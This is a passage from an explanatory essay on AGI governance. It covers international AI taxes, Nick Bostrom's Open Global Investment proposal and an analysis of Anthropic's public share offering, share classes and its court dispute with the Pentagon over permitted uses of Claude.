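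A second part of the 2021 deal would have let countries tax some of the profits of the world's largest companies based on where their customers live. This is closer to the aim of the token tax, but it has never taken effect because it needs a treaty that the United States has not ratified. Governments found it easier to agree on a minimum rate, which lets each country keep what it collects, than on a rule that moves revenue between countries. Countries are also negotiating a tax convention at the UN, where poorer members have more influence, but the United States walked out of those talks in February 2025.

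A country can still collect a tax by itself and send the money abroad. France has done this since 2006 with a small charge on airline tickets, part of which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatments in poorer countries through Unitaid, a global health agency. A few other countries adopted similar charges. An AI tax could work like this without a treaty, but the spending abroad would have to compete with needs at home every year. France, for example, raised its ticket tax sharply in 2025 to reduce its own budget deficit.

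## Open Global Investment, the case for using property and markets

A tax gives the public part of an AI company's profits after the company has earned them. People could also buy part of the company beforehand. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turns this idea into a plan for developing AGI under mostly existing rules. Unlike Mueller, he does not base his case for ordinary property on doubts about the dangers of advanced AI, which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought to a wide readership. He calls the plan "basically the status quo" and says he set it out mainly so that people could compare it with more radical designs.

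### Five parts

Under Open Global Investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people anywhere could buy their shares. Foreign governments, pension funds and even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent of the company for any one country. Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone may buy Class A shares, with one vote each, while Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. These classes can separate control from profit almost completely. If a company had 10 billion Class A shares and 20 million Class C shares, the Class C owners would get 0.2 per cent of the profits and two-thirds of the votes.

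Investors also need to believe that no government will seize the company or its profits. The host government, presumably the American one, would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could even hold keys to its American data centres, which would shut down if too many of those governments withheld their signals, much like the off switches in MacAskill's draft treaty.

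The company would need stronger governance than most. Its board might meet more often and have extra resources for internal oversight, and its charter could let directors put the public good ahead of profit.

Governments would set the rules for responsible development. The host could forbid a product it thought unsafe, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls regulation the other half of the picture but does not cover its details in the paper. Finally, countries would add whatever international agreements proved feasible, from shared safety standards to arms control.

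The plan allows for one such company or several. A single company would be free to slow down, as MacAskill wants his project to be, but the government would have to waive antitrust law and hold back the company's competitors, for example by restricting their access to chips. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. Having several companies is closer to the present situation.

### Why shares might work better than a treaty

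A US government project like the one that built the first atomic bombs would leave out the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who are not American. Bostrom compares such a project with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in the national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. Open investment would therefore spread the gains a little more widely, even though share ownership is very unequal, and taxes on profits and dividends would spread them further.

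Shares compare less favorably with a joint project. If the 760 million people in MacAskill's nine founding countries had equal stakes, the Gini coefficient would be 0.91, about the same as for shares. It would be 0 if the project belonged equally to everyone in the world. Bostrom replies that the people who now hold power and money would probably not agree to the most inclusive designs.

Bostrom's argument about incentives is stronger. Founders, staff and investors would resist a national or treaty project that shut them out, but they would benefit from a wider market for their shares. Politicians and rich families who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose seizing the company. Multinationals protect expensive projects in unstable countries the same way, by taking on prominent local families as co-investors. Chinese investors would gain if an American company succeeded, which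 might make China slightly less eager to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom admits this is certainly not enough to make rivals give up their own projects.

Open investment also needs no treaty and little or no government money, which matters most if AGI arrives soon. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, while industrial states took 24 years to accept the seabed rules. A share sale is much easier than a treaty because it binds no government, but a treaty that takes effect after AGI exists cannot control how companies build it. Bostrom adds that a CERN for AI would have to guard against spies among its international staff.

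In a later version of the paper, Bostrom adds a legal argument that foreigners may be safer as shareholders than as parties to a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to share atomic research during and after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. If Congress passes a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this.

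He also lists exceptions, including asset freezes during national security crises. Such freezes are most likely to affect the rivals whose money the plan is meant to attract. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A 20 per cent stake in Anthropic would have cost China about $350 billion at the company's first-day market value, and Washington could have frozen it.

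### Weaknesses that Bostrom admits

Bostrom calls the plan "very imperfect" and discusses its weaknesses at different points in the paper.

| Weakness | Bostrom's answer |
|---|---|
| People in poor countries would have very little influence | They would have even less over a national project, and governments or charities could buy shares for them |
| The host country would collect most of the tax | It could offer foreign investors concessions, though a treaty would be likelier to secure them |
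| The host might restrict exports of the best AI | Foreign shareholders would still share the profits |
| Rival states might build AGI anyway | They would have stronger reasons to do so if they could not invest |
| A government might seize a very profitable company | Wide ownership, legal protection and assets abroad would make this harder |
| Regulation might be too slow | Officials could work inside the company or sit on an oversight board |
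| Competition might punish a careful company | The government could license only one |
| A company might seem less legitimate than a project run by governments | States and public funds could own part of it |

Taxes, export limits and seizure all come from the host country's power over the company, which selling more shares abroad does little to reduce.

### Five per cent of Anthropic

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, ordinary investors could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta but not directly in Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, more than any company had raised in a first public offering, according to the Associated Press report in Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion. This implies a total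 of about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered about 5.4 per cent of the company. Divided among the 8.2 billion people alive, the whole company was worth about $213 per person, and the part it sold about $12.

Individuals in some rich countries outside the United States could also apply for shares at the offer price. *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (杨, 2026) lists 14 countries with planned sales channels: Britain, Switzerland, Japan, Australia, Canada and nine members of the European Economic Area. Together with the United States, they have about a tenth of the world's people, and none is in Africa or Latin America. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered setting aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individuals, which would have given them at most about 1 per cent of the company.

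Anyone else with access to Nasdaq had to wait for trading to open, at $111.50. Someone who bought at that price paid 34 per cent more than the offer price and had lost 13 per cent by the end of the day. Many more people will own a little of Anthropic through pension funds, or through shares in Amazon and Google, which both have stakes in it.

Votes are much more concentrated. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

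| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
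| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders elect every director whom the Trust does not, unless most of them cannot agree, in which case their votes follow the public's. A foreign government that bought the entire offering therefore could not count on electing a single director. Bostrom lists shareholder votes among the main ways other countries could influence AGI, but Anthropic's offering gives them almost no influence of this kind. It spread the profits more widely while leaving control with the founders and the Trust. Bostrom's plan permits founder shares, but he would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely.

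### People who own no shares

One Anthropic share cost about a month's income for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could invest for people too poor to do so themselves, but they would first need the money. Buying $213 of Anthropic shares for each of Africa's 1.5 billion people would cost about $320 billion, roughly a tenth of the continent's annual output.

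Gifts could do more. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the first day's closing price, these gifts would come to about $213 billion, or 12 per cent of the company, which is more than twice the amount sold in the public offering. Bostrom hoped that organisations with a duty to benefit all humanity would own a significant part of any AGI company, and these gifts would come fairly close to that. But the donors choose the causes, and a poor country has no right to any of the money.

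Other critics object to who gets rich. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, one reader recalled declining to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, so as not to add to the risk of catastrophe. The reader thought the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. The company's value has since grown about 1,750-fold, though new share issues have diluted the early stakes. Bostrom replied that societies should be reluctant to confiscate the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, but that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily, for example by an extra 10 per cent above $1 trillion. A rate close to 100 per cent would be expropriation. He does not say at what point between these rates a tax becomes unacceptable, which leaves unclear whether he would accept Senator Sanders's levy of half a company's stock.

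### Risks that fall on other people

Shareholders receive a company's profits but bear only a small part of any catastrophe it causes. Suppose Anthropic could delay a model at a cost of 1 per cent of its value, or $17.5 billion, and so reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. If people would pay an average of $10 each for that reduction, it is worth $82 billion to the world, and the company should wait. But an investor who would pay $1,000 for their own extra safety would oppose the delay if they held $1 million in shares, because they would lose $10,000, and would support it if they held $10,000 in shares and would lose only $100.

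Bostrom argues that AGI could affect shareholders so much that they would care about more than their dividends. In this example, that is true of anyone with less than $100,000 in shares, so spreading ownership widely does some good. But companies usually give each share one vote, so the owners who would lose most from a delay have the most votes, and people without shares have none.

At Anthropic, the best answer to this objection is the Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and as directors of a public benefit corporation, Anthropic's board members must consider everyone its conduct materially affects. However, the Trust protects outsiders by letting trustees, rather than shareholders, choose most of the directors, which departs from ordinary market rules. It also depends on very few people. In October it had four trustees, all from American institutions, and one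 empty seat.

Another commenter pointed to tobacco and fossil fuels as industries where profit led people to act against the public interest. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. Critics do have a reason when it comes to catastrophic risk, because a company's owners profit directly from developing AGI faster. But a government racing another country has a similar motive, so moving AGI into a state laboratory would not remove the problem.

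### When a government overrides a company

Bostrom thinks his plan would create a "dual veto", because either the company or the host government could block a dangerous product, whereas in a national project only the government could. So far the American government has supplied little of the regulation its veto would require, since its June 2026 scheme for early access to powerful models is voluntary.

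Protection against expropriation could also make regulation harder. A long safety halt might destroy most of a company's value, and investors could call that a seizure. When Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris sued under an investment treaty. The company lost in 2015, but the case took four years, a very long time in AI development.

The company's half of the veto works only if it can refuse its own government. Anthropic's contracts forbade using Claude, its AI model, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. On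 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

Anthropic kept its property through the dispute, including its model weights. It also kept most of its customers, and eight weeks after the ruling investors paid $81 billion for its shares. This supports Bostrom's view that property rights are hard to override, even for a government in open conflict with the owner. But the Pentagon could punish the company without taking its property, so the constitutional right to compensation gave little protection, and a promise not to nationalise Anthropic would not have helped either.

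Anthropic's refusal achieved only part of its purpose. It kept Claude out of the forbidden uses, but the Pentagon can buy AI from any developer that accepts its terms. Bostrom foresaw that when several companies compete, one may sell what another refuses to. The ban on surveillance also protected only Americans. Foreign investors may own part of Anthropic, but they had no vote on whether the company should ask for the same protection for them.

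The ruling could make other companies less willing to refuse. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also cited a conflicting decision by a federal court in California, which had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

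The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the exclusion stands, and a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon will have to weigh the risk of being excluded if it refuses a Pentagon request.
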